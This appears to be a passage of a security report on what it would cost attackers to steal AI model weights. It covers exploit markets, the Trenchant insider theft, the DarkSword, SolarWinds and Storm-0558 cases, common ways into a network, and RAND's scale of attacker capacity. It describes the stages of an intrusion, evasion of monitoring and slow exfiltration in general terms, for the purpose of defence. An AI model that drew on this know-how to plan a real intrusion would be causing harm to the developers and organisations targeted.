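The US government develops some exploits itself and increasingly buys others from contractors. The large contractors, such as L3Harris and RTX, also supply it with other software or weapons. When they can't meet a requirement, they turn to smaller firms and individual researchers, some of them abroad. These small suppliers rarely deal with the government directly, because it demands security clearances, audited accounts and compliance with many other rules. Each contractor in between adds to the price.

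Secrecy also creates waste. Vendors told DeSombre Bernsen that some agencies won't say which product they want to attack, so a firm may spend months on an exploit that nobody buys. Other agencies have bought a company's entire catalogue to hide which item they wanted. A small firm may make only one or two sales a year, and one faulty exploit can bankrupt it.

US agencies also face a legal check that has no Chinese equivalent. When an agency buys an individual exploit, the flaw has to go through the VEP, the government's disclosure review, which can lead to a patch, unless the agency gets a waiver for an urgent need. In China, even flaws reported so that they can be patched can end up being used in attacks.

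The Chinese government gets more use out of an exploit than American agencies do, because they pay for stealth and guard their purchases even from one another. DeSombre Bernsen found that in China an elite team uses a new flaw first, and other groups get it once somebody else has discovered it. In early January 2021, a Chinese group was already exploiting a flaw in Microsoft Exchange when a Taiwanese researcher reported it. Several other Chinese groups were using it before Microsoft released a patch on 2 March, and mass exploitation began a day later. The reporting rules didn't exist until months afterward, so the sharing doesn't depend on them.

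Sharing an exploit widely also makes it much more likely to be caught. China seems to accept this risk because its agencies suffer little when someone exposes them. An agency that exposure would harm has more reason to pay for an exploit that nobody else has.

An AI developer would find it very hard to infer a Chinese attacker's costs from Western price lists. The Chinese government may give a group an exploit for free. It also deliberately holds down what it pays contractors, so even a Chinese invoice would be a poor guide to what the same work costs elsewhere.

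### The theft at L3Harris Trenchant

Peter Williams, an Australian, worked for his country's signals intelligence agency before joining the companies that became Trenchant, the exploit development arm of L3Harris. He rose to general manager, according to Lawfare, and used the position to steal from his employer.

Williams took eight exploit components from Trenchant over three years, according to the Justice Department's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months*. Trenchant meant to sell them only to the US government and selected allies, but he sold them to a Russian broker for cryptocurrency. He pleaded guilty in October 2025 to two counts of stealing trade secrets and was sentenced in February 2026 to 87 months in prison. The US Treasury sanctioned the broker and confirmed that it was Operation Zero, CyberScoop reported.

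Prosecutors said that Williams sold the components for "up to $4 million". He admitted to making $1.3 million from the sales, according to *Former L3Harris Trenchant boss jailed for selling hacking tools to Russian broker*, a news report. The most likely explanation for the gap is that the larger sum includes money he never received, since his contracts provided for an initial payment and then further payments for support. The judge ordered him to forfeit $1.3 million, along with cryptocurrency, a house, watches and jewellery.

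The eight components would have earned him at most $500,000 each on average, and he actually made only about $160,000 each. The same broker was advertising $20 million for a phone exploit. Components are worth less than a complete chain, and someone selling stolen goods can't bargain as hard as their rightful owner. Still, this is one of the few cases in which court proceedings have revealed what a broker paid, and it was a small fraction of the advertised maximum.

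Williams admitted that the theft cost his employer $35 million, 27 times what he made from it. This suggests that a thief can charge little for something that was expensive to develop, because he has no failed projects to pay for. Operation Zero got the work of a leading Western laboratory without employing anyone who could have done it, along with technical support from a senior manager at the laboratory.

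Outsiders steal exploits too. DeSombre Bernsen notes that North Korean hackers have repeatedly targeted researchers around the world to get their tools. An attacker can also copy an exploit after seeing someone else use it. Chinese groups used a flaw linked to the US National Security Agency's tools before those tools leaked in 2017. They may have captured the American exploit and rebuilt it, or found the same flaw on their own.

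### DarkSword

DarkSword is an exploit chain that uses six flaws to take complete control of an iPhone. Schneier (2026) describes it in *DarkSword Malware* as probably the work of a government. If chains like this were as exclusive as their prices suggest, we would expect a single owner to be using it on a few carefully chosen people.

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Proliferation of DarkSword* (2026), by contrast, describes an exploit chain that several groups used within a few months. In early November 2025, a group that Google couldn't name was using it against people in Saudi Arabia, through a website that imitated Snapchat. Later that month it appeared in Turkey, in activity that Google linked to PARS Defense, a Turkish commercial surveillance vendor, and in January 2026 another customer of the same vendor used it in Malaysia. From December 2025 at the latest, a suspected Russian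 espionage group was planting it on Ukrainian websites to infect visitors.

At least four operators in four countries had the chain within about three months, and Google thinks others probably had it too. The group in Saudi Arabia ran a version with mistakes that made it load the wrong exploit for some phones, while PARS Defense took more care to hide its activity. Google didn't establish how the chain spread. The developers may have sold it several times, or a customer may have passed it on or lost it.

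The Russian group was still using DarkSword in March 2026. Google had reported the flaws to Apple in late 2025, and Apple had fixed all six by March, so the chain then consisted only of n-days. The same group had earlier used Coruna, another iPhone exploit kit that had spread among several users. Getting a second advanced iPhone tool doesn't seem to have been very hard, at least for this group.

### Do high prices keep exploits in few hands?

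High prices, exclusive sales and vetting by sellers probably keep ordinary criminals away from the newest iPhone exploit chains for a while. Very few organisations can spend $7 million on a tool that may stop working next month. A buyer who has paid for exclusivity has good reason not to share the tool, and careful sellers turn away customers they don't know. The users of DarkSword that Google could identify were a surveillance vendor, its customers and a suspected state group.

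But high prices also give vendors a reason to sell the same exploit chain more than once. If a chain costs $7 million to obtain, a vendor with ten customers can recover the money by charging each of them $700,000, and none of those customers needs an exploit developer. High prices also make theft more tempting, as they evidently did for Williams. They don't restrain a state that gets its flaws through a reporting rule or a contest.

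A high price mostly buys a head start. The first owner can use an exploit against well-protected targets while nobody is looking for it. Later users pay less, but a patch may already be available. The head start lasted only weeks for the Exchange flaw, while some of the exploits in RAND's study of a private research group stayed secret for more than a decade.

Quick updates protect an AI developer from some of the later users of an exploit chain, but not from the first. The developer also can't assume that the first user is one of a few rich states, because a vendor's smallest government customer may have received the same chain on the same day as those states.

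## From one exploit to a complete intrusion

An exploit for the gateway that a company's staff use to connect from home gives an attacker control of that one device. An AI developer keeps its model weights on other machines, which accept only certain accounts and may belong to a separate network. The attacker still has to find the weights, get an account that can reach them, and copy them out. Any of these steps can fail even if the exploit worked.

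### What the other stages take

The stages of an intrusion call for different resources and run into different defences:

| Stage | What the attacker gains | What it takes | Defence it meets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | A picture of the staff, suppliers and exposed systems | Analysts and time | Very little, because most of it happens outside the company |
| First access | One machine or account inside | An exploit, a password or somebody's help | Patches, login checks, staff who refuse odd requests |
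| Gaining privileges | An administrator's permissions | Specialists in the victim's software | Narrow permissions, credentials that soon expire |
| Lateral movement | A position close to the weights | Knowledge of the network | Barriers between parts of the network, logs of internal traffic |
| Exfiltration | A copy outside the company | Servers to receive it and a route that looks normal | Limits and alarms on outgoing data |
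| Staying unnoticed | Time to finish | Discipline and spare ways in | Monitoring software and people who look for intruders |

Few people have all the skills an intrusion requires. An exploit developer may know one product in great depth, whereas the people who run an intrusion need to know how large companies organise their networks. Somebody also needs some experience of machine learning to recognise what is worth taking, because an intruder at an AI developer might find hundreds of sets of weights, most of them from abandoned experiments. A few versatile people could share these jobs, so there is no fixed minimum team size, but they would work more slowly.

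The operation also needs servers and accounts that don't lead back to the attacker, and replacements for any that defenders discover. UNC5221, a Chinese espionage group that Google Cloud tracked in 2025, sent its instructions through legitimate outside services so that the traffic looked like ordinary business. Renting a server costs little, but it is expensive to run many of them for months without making a mistake that connects them to one another or to the attacker.

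Outsiders rarely know a company's network in detail, so they have to learn about it once they have broken in. UNC5221 searched internal documentation and administrators' records for passwords. In one case it copied a backup of the system that managed a company's most powerful credentials and analysed the copy elsewhere, where the victim couldn't see the work. An employee would already have known much of this, which is one reason insiders are so valuable to an attacker.

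A complete intrusion takes patience. Mandiant, the part of Google Cloud that investigates break-ins, found that espionage groups had spent a median of 122 days in the victim's network before anyone detected them, compared with 14 days for intruders of all kinds. One suspected Chinese group installed a backdoor (a hidden way back in) called BRICKSTORM on the systems that run companies' virtual machines, and stayed for 393 days on average.

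These periods give an idea of how long an attacker may have to pay a team, but not of how long the work took, because they include time after the intruders had found what they came for. Five people at an assumed $150,000 a year each would cost about $250,000 over 122 days and $800,000 over 393 days. A team could also work on several victims at once, which would reduce the cost of each intrusion.

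Intruders are often most exposed when they move data out. Google Cloud describes how another Chinese group, UNC5807, moved stolen communications data to devices at the edge of the victim's network, where monitoring was weaker, before sending it to its own servers. Model weights are harder to steal this way because of their size. Copying a terabyte evenly over 122 days means moving about 8 gigabytes a day, which is less conspicuous than moving it all in one night but gives the developer four months to notice, during which it may also release a better model.

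### Operation Triangulation

In 2023 researchers at Kaspersky, a security company in Moscow, analyzed an attack on their colleagues' iPhones. The attack, which they named Operation Triangulation, began with a message that the phone processed without showing the owner anything. The attackers then used four zero-days to take control of the phone and install spyware. Larin, Bezvershenko and Kucherin (2023), who had reported more than thirty other zero-days that attackers were using, considered it the most sophisticated attack chain they had seen.

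The operation lasted four years and reached "dozens if not thousands of iPhones", according to an account quoted in Schneier on Security's *New iPhone Exploit Uses Four Zero-Days* (2024). Researchers have studied the exploits in great detail, but the number of phones reached is only roughly known.

Nobody has published an estimate of how many people worked on the attack, but the code shows considerable effort. One of the exploits had around 11,000 lines. The attackers also had two separate programs for taking over the core of the phone's operating system, which used the same flaws but had almost nothing else in common. Perhaps two teams wrote them, or the attackers bought them from different suppliers.

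Much of the work went into avoiding discovery. The attackers erased the traces of the first exploits and checked that they had the right victim before sending the next one. The spyware existed only in the phone's memory, so restarting the phone removed it. Security Affairs reports that without a restart, it deleted itself after 30 days unless the attackers extended the period. This left less evidence, but the attackers had to reinfect a phone whenever its owner restarted it.

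The scarcest resource in Operation Triangulation was probably knowledge of one feature of Apple's chips, which more programmers would not necessarily have discovered. Recent iPhones have a hardware protection that should have stopped the attackers even after they had defeated the software. They got around it with this feature, which the phone's own software didn't use and no public document described. Larin and colleagues couldn't explain how the attackers had learned of it, but thought Apple might once have revealed it by accident in an early software release. Theft of internal documents or help from an insider would also explain it, though there is no public evidence of either.

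Even this attack reached only people's phones. An AI engineer's phone would give an intruder private messages and perhaps some login codes, which could be very useful, but the weights would be stored elsewhere.

### SolarWinds

SolarWinds is an American company whose Orion software helps large organisations manage their networks. Hackers whom US officials linked to the Russian state broke into the company and hid a backdoor in Orion, so customers installed the backdoor with a routine update.

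The SolarWinds attackers worked slowly. Cybersecurity Dive reports that they entered the company's systems on 4 September 2019 and ran their first known test eight days later. In October, an Orion update carried some of their test code to customers. They deployed the real backdoor on 20 February 2020, 169 days after getting in. SolarWinds' chief executive later said they had started probing the network in January 2019, according to a news report reposted on MalwareTips.

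Krebs on Security (2021) describes a purpose-built tool that waited until SolarWinds was assembling the software and then inserted the backdoor, with safeguards to keep the company's developers from noticing. SolarWinds then digitally signed the update as usual, so a customer who checked the signature would have found that the update came from SolarWinds.

SolarWinds distributed the tainted updates to its 18,000 Orion customers between March and June 2020, according to the Belfer Center's *A review of our current cyber incident response*. The attackers removed their code from SolarWinds' systems in June. SolarWinds learned of the attack only on 12 December, more than 15 months after the break-in, when the security company FireEye told it.

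For the customers, the backdoor was only the first stage of an intrusion. The attackers went on to breach nine federal agencies and about 100 companies, or 0.6 per cent of those 18,000 customers. The update only installed the backdoor, so the attackers still had to choose these victims, find their way around each network and get the data out.

How many people this took is disputed. Defense One's *Tech exec to Congress* (2021) reports that Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, told a Senate committee it was likely "at least a thousand" skilled people. Microsoft had estimated how many engineers the attackers would have needed for the engineering steps it had seen in the attack. Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft* adds that the attackers had rewritten only about 4,000 of the millions of lines of code in the Orion update, and that Microsoft put 500 of its own engineers on the investigation.

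Errata Security (2021), a blog by a security programmer, argues that Microsoft was judging the attackers' work by the standards of a software company. The programmer spent about six months writing a popular program that would cost several million dollars to replicate, according to the usual estimating tools. Attackers only have to write code that does what they need, without specifications or a formal development process. A consultant quoted in National Technology News' *Microsoft Says Thousands Behind SolarWinds Hack* compared Microsoft's estimate to "plucking a number out of the air", although he also thought many people must have been involved.

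These criticisms are convincing about the backdoor, since it doesn't take a thousand people to write 4,000 lines of code, however carefully they work. The intrusions that followed are harder to judge. They would have taken 327 people if each of the 109 victims occupied three, but only 37 if one person could handle three victims. The true figure could therefore be well below a thousand, and an attack on a single AI developer through one of its suppliers would need far fewer people than the whole campaign. Microsoft also had some interest in making the attack look overwhelming, because its customers were among the victims.

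Few other attackers had both a position inside a supplier that thousands of organisations trusted and the patience to wait months before using it. An attacker who wanted quick results might well have deployed the backdoor in September and lost the whole operation when a SolarWinds developer noticed something odd.

### Storm-0558

When somebody logs in to an online mailbox, the provider issues a digital pass, called a token, and signs it with a secret key. The mail system lets in anyone whose token has a valid signature. In 2023 a Chinese espionage group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558 had one of Microsoft's signing keys, so it could forge its own tokens.

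The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), an official US investigation, found that the group got into the mailboxes of 22 organisations and 503 related personal accounts. The victims included the US commerce secretary and the ambassador to China. The group had access to some mailboxes for at least six weeks and downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

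Microsoft had created the key in 2016 for consumer accounts, but a flaw in how its systems checked tokens meant that the key also worked for organisations' mailboxes. Nobody outside the group seems to have known about the flaw, so it counts as a zero-day, though it would have been useless without the key. Microsoft had planned to retire the key in March 2021 but stopped replacing such keys that year after the manual process caused a major outage.

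How the group got the key is still unknown. Microsoft investigated 46 hypotheses, including theft by an insider and the use of a quantum computer. In September 2023 it published the explanation it considered most probable, but it later admitted that it had found no evidence for that explanation.

The theft may have begun with an earlier break-in. After Microsoft bought Affirmed Networks in 2020, it gave one of that company's engineers access to its corporate network. Microsoft believes Storm-0558 had already compromised the engineer's device. Between April and August 2021, the group used the engineer's account to enter the network and look for documents about how Microsoft manages identities and logins. Microsoft has no direct evidence that the theft began this way, but if it did, preparations took about two years.

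The group's interest in login systems goes back much further. Investigators have linked it to the 2009 attacks on Google and more than two dozen other companies, and to the 2011 theft of secrets behind RSA's login devices, which tens of millions of people used. Google told the board that the group behind the earlier attacks had tried to find out which engineers worked on login software and where companies kept their keys. This kind of expertise takes years to build, and price lists don't include it.

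The servers were a weaker part of the operation. Storm-0558 had once used more sophisticated hidden networks, but Microsoft believes an earlier disruption forced it to use something simpler. Five days after the State Department reported the intrusion, US authorities had a copy of a rented server's disk, from which they learned more about what the group had done.

The State Department discovered the intrusion because it paid for a more detailed log of access to its mailboxes and had written its own alert for unusual entries. Few other victims, if any, had bought the same log. The US cybersecurity agency later concluded that the attackers couldn't have avoided leaving entries in it. Storm-0558 could open almost any mailbox in Microsoft's email service but chose relatively few, which Microsoft attributes partly to fear of detection. The key was therefore the scarce resource, because Storm-0558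 risked losing it with each use.

AI developers also have signing keys and administrator accounts, and an intruder who stole one could skip much of the work of lateral movement. But emails are easier to copy than weights. At an assumed 100 kilobytes each, 60,000 emails come to 6 gigabytes, less than a hundredth of a terabyte. The case shows that a capable group can get through a cloud provider's login system, but it is much weaker evidence of whether the group could copy out a large model unnoticed.

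### Getting in without a zero-day

Microsoft invalidated the stolen key on 24 June 2023. Almost immediately, Storm-0558 went back to phishing to regain access to the same mailboxes. Phishing messages trick people into giving up their passwords or running malicious software, and any criminal can send them.

Google Cloud gives the following breakdown for the break-ins that Mandiant investigated in 2025, leaving out those for which it couldn't establish how the attacker got in:

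| Way in | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Exploit | 32% |
| Phishing by phone | 11% |
| Access from another group's earlier break-in | 10% |
| Stolen credentials | 9% |
| Malicious or compromised website | 8% |
| Phishing by email | 6% |
| Insider | 6% |
| Compromised third party | 5% |
| Other | 13% |

**Stolen credentials** often come from malware that collects passwords, from old leaks, or from code in which a programmer has left a key. One criminal group, UNC6395, copied large amounts of data from companies and searched it automatically for more keys. AI developers have a lot of code and many automated systems that log in to one another, so they have many keys to track. Instead of a password, some thieves steal the token that a service issues after login. The token may let them in without a second login check, because the real user has already passed it.

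**Deception of staff** has shifted from email to the telephone. Email phishing fell from 22 per cent of cases in 2022 to 6 per cent in 2025. A filter can stop a suspicious email but can do little about a live caller who adapts to the conversation. The criminals whom Google Cloud tracks as UNC3944 rang IT help desks, posed as employees and asked for new passwords. The main expense is a persuasive caller who has done some research on the company.

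**Insiders** were mostly North Koreans who had got jobs as IT workers under false identities. Their main purpose was to earn money for the regime, but they also had access to their employers' systems for a median of 122 days before anyone found out, and in several cases for more than a year. Other groups bribed employees or contractors for their credentials. Recruiting an insider takes time, and the person approached may call the police, but an insider can provide both access and knowledge of the network.

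Attacks through **compromised suppliers** can be simpler than SolarWinds. UNC6395 broke into one online software provider, stole the tokens that connected the provider to its customers, and used them to take the customers' data. A suspected Iranian group got into a company through a remote desktop that the company had set up for an outside vendor. In both cases the attackers used access that the victims had deliberately given to a supplier.

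Attackers can also use access that another group has already gained. Mandiant saw some groups hand access to a partner within 30 seconds, so a more capable group may already be using a minor infection that a company plans to clean up next week.

**Unpatched n-days** are included in the 32 per cent for exploits, which does not separate old flaws from new ones. At least four groups probably used a flaw in a product from SAP, a business software maker, before the patch came out in April 2025, and six more used it afterwards. Network devices are particularly vulnerable because companies are reluctant to switch them off for updates, and some companies leave them out of their patching programmes.

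### Do advanced attackers need zero-days?

Security specialists often say that even the best attackers mostly use ordinary methods, and there is good evidence for this. RAND acknowledged that most operations rely on n-days, and Google Cloud found that state espionage groups often prefer stolen credentials and the victim's own software tools to custom malware. These are cheaper and give defenders less to notice.

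The flaws that Mandiant's investigators encountered most often in 2025 were zero-days in internet-facing business software. UNC5221 used two zero-days in the same remote-access product within three months. Capable groups probably wouldn't keep finding or buying such exploits if stolen passwords were always enough.

Devices at the edge of a network are a sensible place to use zero-days because they must accept outside connections, staff logins pass through them, and they are often poorly monitored. Exploiting one lets an attacker in without deceiving anyone who might report it. UNC5221 then took real credentials from the compromised device and logged in with them. An investigator who looked only at the later activity would see ordinary methods.

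The statistics may also understate the use of zero-days by states. Many companies keep logs for only 90 days, and network devices keep few records at all. The average BRICKSTORM intrusion lasted 393 days, so by the time someone discovers such an intrusion, the evidence of how it began has probably gone, and the case is left out of the breakdown. Some of the missing cases must have begun with a stolen password, so it's impossible to say how large the effect is, but the longest and most careful intrusions are the most likely to be missing.

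Most attacks, and most of the work within an advanced one, therefore do rely on ordinary methods. But an AI developer with strong login checks, a careful help desk and prompt patching still can't ignore zero-days. Those measures would stop many criminals, but a state could still recruit an insider, go through a supplier or use a zero-day on the gateway. At the prices brokers advertise for server exploits, the zero-day might cost no more than a year's pay for the team that uses it.

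## Which states, companies and criminal groups have the means

Many organisations could afford a zero-day exploit for a company's gateway, but far fewer have a team that could then find a frontier model's weights and copy a terabyte out of the network unnoticed. RAND devised its scale of operational capacity to describe these differences between attackers.

### RAND's five grades of attacker

RAND defines each grade by comparison with a hypothetical team, which may be larger or smaller than the real one. An OC3 operation, for example, is at most about as capable as one by ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to $1 million on it.

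| Grade | People | Time | Budget | Infrastructure | Prior access to the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateur attempts | One person with limited professional expertise in security | Several days | Up to $1,000 | None | None |
| OC2: professional opportunistic efforts | One person who is broadly capable in security | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal | None |
| OC3: cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced security professionals, or insiders with much less expertise | Several months | Up to $1 million, and much less for insiders | Major attack infrastructure, already in place | None for outsiders, significant for insiders |
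| OC4: standard operations by leading institutions | 100 people experienced in security, human intelligence, physical operations and other fields | A year | Up to $10 million | Vast, plus state resources such as legal cover and interception of communications | Not specified |
| OC5: top-priority operations by the top institutions | 1,000 people whose expertise is years ahead of the public state of the art | Years | Up to $1 billion | State-level, with the same state resources | Developed over decades |

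The budgets look odd when divided by the number of people. An OC4 team has only $100,000 per person per year, which would barely cover the salary of a good security specialist in the United States and leave little or nothing for exploits. An OC3 team has $200,000 if "several months" means six, and an OC5 team that works for three years has about $330,000.

The OC4 figure makes sense only for an institution that already owns its tools and servers, or pays its staff badly. A billionaire without an intelligence agency could not buy an OC4 operation for $10 million.

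The grades describe operations, so one organisation can carry out operations at several grades. RAND grades attacks by experienced hackers as OC1 when they target the whole internet at random, and attacks by capable groups as OC2 when the group puts little effort into a target. RAND also thinks the top cyber-capable nations can carry out more than 100 OC4 operations a year. *Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a set of predictions about the security of AI developers, gives this as a worldwide total, but RAND's wording more naturally means that each of these nations could carry out that many. On that reading, OC4 attacks are routine work for a major intelligence agency, and an AI developer wouldn't have to be near the top of the agency's target list to face one.

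A single scale can't describe every attacker well. RAND assumes that each grade of attacker can do everything the lower grades can, and acknowledges that this is a simplification. Some attackers are excellent at one thing and poor at the rest, such as a disgruntled researcher who has access to the weights but can't write an exploit, or an expert exploit developer who knows nobody at the company.

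### What each grade can probably do

RAND interviewed 32 people about these questions, including government security specialists and staff of AI companies. Experts scored how feasible each of the 38 attack vectors was for each grade, then commented on the draft scores and debated them in workshops. Most experts commented on fewer than half of the vectors. RAND based its final scores on what it considered the centre of opinion and disregarded any claim that a known case contradicted.

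A score of 1 means that a single operation has up to a 20 per cent chance of success. Each further point adds 20 percentage points, so a score of 5 means more than 80 per cent. These are some of the scores from RAND:

| Attack vector | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacking software that lacks an available patch | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Finding and exploiting a zero-day | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
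| Having zero-days available at scale | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Deceiving staff | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Expanding access already gained | 2 | 3 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Compromising services or equipment the company uses | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Bribing an employee | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Getting an agent hired | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Eavesdropping and wiretaps | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Reaching a network with no outside connection | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
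| Armed break-in | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |

Over the full list, an OC1 operation has no vector with a score of 4 or 5, which would mean at least a 60 per cent chance. OC2 has two, OC3 has 13, OC4 has 18 and OC5 has 29. The biggest increases are therefore from the lone professional to the organised group, and from a state's routine operations to its top priorities. Nine vectors have a score of 1 all the way up to OC3, such as armed break-in and getting an agent hired. (RAND's text says eight, but its table shows nine.)

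These scores can easily make the danger look greater than it is. RAND assumed that the victim was an average technology company with only basic security, and counted an attack as a success if it was a useful step towards stealing the weights. It also scored whichever member of a grade was best at each attack. OC3 is a very mixed group, so the score for one vector may reflect a criminal syndicate and the score for another a senior employee. Few OC3 attackers, if any, could use all 13 promising vectors.

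If an attacker needs to exploit a zero-day and then expand the resulting access, the midpoints of the ranges imply that an OC2 operation would manage both roughly 15 per cent of the time (0.3 × 0.5), an OC3 operation 63 per cent (0.7 × 0.9) and an OC4 operation 81 per cent (0.9 × 0.9). This calculation treats the steps as independent, which probably understates the attacker's chances somewhat, because the experts had already allowed for whether the attacker could do the work that comes before each step.

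The scores may also be too low for the most capable attackers. The experts agreed fairly well about OC1 to OC3 but much less about OC4 and OC5, particularly on spying, physical entry and attacks through suppliers. Few people have seen such operations, and those who have can't say much about them. RAND assumes that states use some methods that outside specialists haven't discovered.

All the scores date from 2024 or earlier, before AI agents could do much of this work. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) found in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* that the agents of April 2026 made offensive capabilities much more widely available, even to people without special expertise. The OC1 and OC2 scores are therefore probably the most out of date.

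Stealing algorithmic insights takes less capacity than stealing weights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues used RAND's five attacker grades and asked experts about 44 attack vectors, six of them specific to insights. The experts thought even an attacker in the lowest grade, OC1, could succeed with several of these, including exposed passwords, deception, compromised software components and former employees. Such attacks mostly depend on the defender's mistakes. Dean suggests that a $5,000 bribe to an office cleaner, within an OC2 attacker's budget, might be enough.

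Dean also assumes that about 0.5 per cent of the relevant staff at a leading US developer, or five in every 1,000, are leaking secrets to a rival state. He says this roughly matches the share of spies among the 1,000 most important people on the Manhattan Project. The figure is a guess based on a single precedent from the 1940s, but even at a tenth of that rate, a developer with 1,000 such staff would have about a 39 per cent chance of employing at least one spy (1 − 0.9995¹⁰⁰⁰).

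### Where real attackers fall on the scale

RAND's definitions name types of attacker but no countries or companies. The grades below are estimates of the most capable operation each attacker could plausibly mount, and some rest on much better evidence than others.

| Attacker | Highest plausible grade | Main weakness of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| China | OC5 | The best-known staff figure comes from a foreign police chief |
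| United States | OC5 | Key figures date from 2011 to 2020 |
| Close US allies | OC4 alone, OC5 jointly with the US | Their own contribution to joint work is hard to separate |
| Russia | OC5 | Estimates of team size are disputed |
| Israel | OC4, possibly OC5 | Mostly inference from one joint operation and a spyware industry |
| North Korea | OC4 | The budget figure is old and second-hand |
| Iran | OC3 to OC4 | Known attacks show willingness more than skill |
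| Commercial surveillance vendors | OC3, but much better at phones | Outsiders can rarely tell a vendor's work from its customer's |
| Ransomware groups | OC3 | Many of their victims are poorly protected |
| Small expert teams | OC2 to OC3 | They mostly sell their work and stay out of sight |

#### China and the United States

American intelligence agencies called China "the most active and persistent cyber threat" to US networks in their 2024 assessment, which the Atlantic Council quotes. The Storm-0558 and BRICKSTORM intrusions support this. China's rules on reporting software flaws also give Chinese groups a supply of flaws they don't have to buy.

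The size of China's workforce is much less certain. RAND cites FBI director Christopher Wray, who implied in 2023 that China had more than 175,000 hackers. He was speaking to the congressional subcommittee that decides on the FBI's budget, so he had a reason to make the threat sound large. At 100 people each, 175,000 hackers could staff 1,750 OC4 operations at once. But so few people in the world can write exploits at the highest level that most of the 175,000, if they exist, must do simpler work.

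US spy agencies carried out 231 cyber operations in 2011 and planned to place millions of implants (hidden software or hardware) in other people's systems, according to documents reported by the Washington Post. In 2020 the Defense Department set aside at least $3.7 billion for cyber operations and $2.6 billion for training. At RAND's ceiling of $10 million each, $3.7 billion would pay for 370 OC4 operations. That money also has to cover many other things, and outsiders don't know how large the 231 operations were, but both figures fit the claim that a leading state can mount more than 100 such operations a year.

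The United States probably has less need to break into American AI developers than any other state, because it can use laws, contracts and courts instead. It is more likely to target a Chinese developer. RAND warns that developers will find it much harder to protect their weights in countries whose intelligence services have a history of acting against domestic organisations, because those services can gain access openly.

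Money and staff don't guarantee good operations. The researcher Max Smeets's book *No Shortcuts* is about why states struggle to build military cyber forces. The host who interviewed him for Hear This Idea's *Max Smeets on Barriers to Cyberweapons* found that many past operations looked messier and less successful than the press had made out. But the difficulties military forces face don't necessarily apply to theft, because disabling a target at an agreed hour is harder than spying, where a failed attempt can be repeated the next month.

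US allies such as Britain and Australia share some of the American advantages. For example, L3Harris Trenchant intended its exploits for the US government and selected allies. An ally with a few good teams and access to such tools could mount an OC4 operation. An OC5 operation requires 1,000 specialists, whom a smaller country could hardly spare without American help.

#### Russia, Israel, North Korea and Iran

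The main evidence for putting Russia at OC5 is the patience and skill shown in the SolarWinds operation. Microsoft's estimate of the team's size would match OC5 exactly, but it is too doubtful to add much support. An attacker who could break into about a hundred organisations through an operation like SolarWinds could presumably put a similar effort into one.

The best-known evidence of Israel's capability is Stuxnet, malware that damaged centrifuges in Iran's nuclear programme. Experts widely attribute it to the United States and Israel together, so it doesn't show what Israel could have done alone. Israeli companies, including NSO Group, also sell advanced phone spyware, which suggests that many people in the country have the right skills. Given this evidence, it is fairly safe to rate Israel at OC4 and plausible to rate it at OC5. As with other US allies, there is more reason to think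 Israel could attack an American developer than to expect that it would.

North Korea is one of the few states whose cyber budget has been publicly estimated. RAND cites an allegation that it spends 10 to 20 per cent of its military budget on cyber operations, or $400 million to $800 million a year. The source is a 2015 BBC report about a defector, so the figure is old and hard to check. Taken at face value, it would pay for 40 to 80 OC4 operations a year. A three-year OC5 operation at the top of RAND's cost range would cost about $330 million a year, or 40 to 80 per cent of the cyber budget. North Korea seems unlikely to spend that much on stealing a model that will be out of date by the time the operation ends, though it might for a nuclear secret.

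North Korea is unusually good at getting its own people hired by companies it targets. RAND's experts thought this difficult, giving a typical OC4 operation a 40 to 60 per cent chance of success. North Korean IT workers have since done it under false identities, though to earn wages rather than steal secrets. The regime could try the same method with an AI developer, but applicants for jobs near the model weights would face closer screening.

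RAND names Iran, along with China, Russia and North Korea, in a study of attacks on critical American infrastructure, such as power and water. This shows that Iran is willing to attack the United States but shows little about its skill, because infrastructure includes small utilities that can't afford good security. The suspected Iranian break-in through a supplier's remote desktop was sensible but not especially advanced. Iran has intelligence services and legal cover, which OC3 groups lack, and it may be able to reach OC4 for a target it cares about.

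#### Vendors, criminals and small teams

Commercial surveillance vendors don't fit neatly on the OC scale. The best of them have phone exploits that most states couldn't develop, but they specialise in repeatedly breaking into individuals' phones, which doesn't require knowing how a company organises its servers. On their own, they probably belong in OC3. Their customers, though, are governments, which can add legal cover, intercepted communications and agents on the ground. A vendor and a mid-sized state might therefore manage something close to an OC4 operation that neither could run alone.

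Ransomware groups, which steal data or lock victims out of their own systems and demand payment, fit OC3 well. The best of them can clearly get zero-days, which used to be the main question about their abilities. Charrier and colleagues found that the criminal group FIN11 or its associates had used zero-days in four of the past five years. In 2025, attackers who claimed a link to the CL0P extortion brand, which has been used mostly by FIN11, broke into companies through a flaw in Oracle's business software. They were exploiting the flaw by 9 August at the latest, weeks before a patch was available, and then emailed executives to say they had the companies' data.

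In July 2025, another criminal group, UNC2165, used a zero-day to get into victims' systems, which Google had not known it to do before. This supports RAND's score of 4 for an OC3 group's ability to find and exploit a zero-day, although the criminals may have bought theirs. It is weaker evidence about RAND's score of 2 for having zero-days available at scale. One good zero-day every year or so is enough for extortion, because the criminals can use it on hundreds of companies at once, but an attacker who wants to get into one particular company needs a zero-day in a product that company uses.

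Small expert teams have the opposite problem. Seven or eight first-rate exploit developers could very likely produce an exploit for an AI developer's gateway in three months, but their salaries would cost roughly $1 million, the most an OC3 operation can spend. That would leave no money for servers or for people to run the intrusion. Selling the exploit is safer and needs no extra staff, so such a team matters to an AI developer mainly as a supplier to somebody else.

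### Google's count of zero-days in 2025

Google's review of 2025, by Charrier and colleagues, is the most detailed recent public count of who uses zero-days. Google recorded 90 that year, down from 100 in 2023 but up from 78 in 2024, and attributed 42 of them to some kind of attacker:

| Attacker | Attributed | Likely | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial surveillance vendors | 15 | 3 | 18 |
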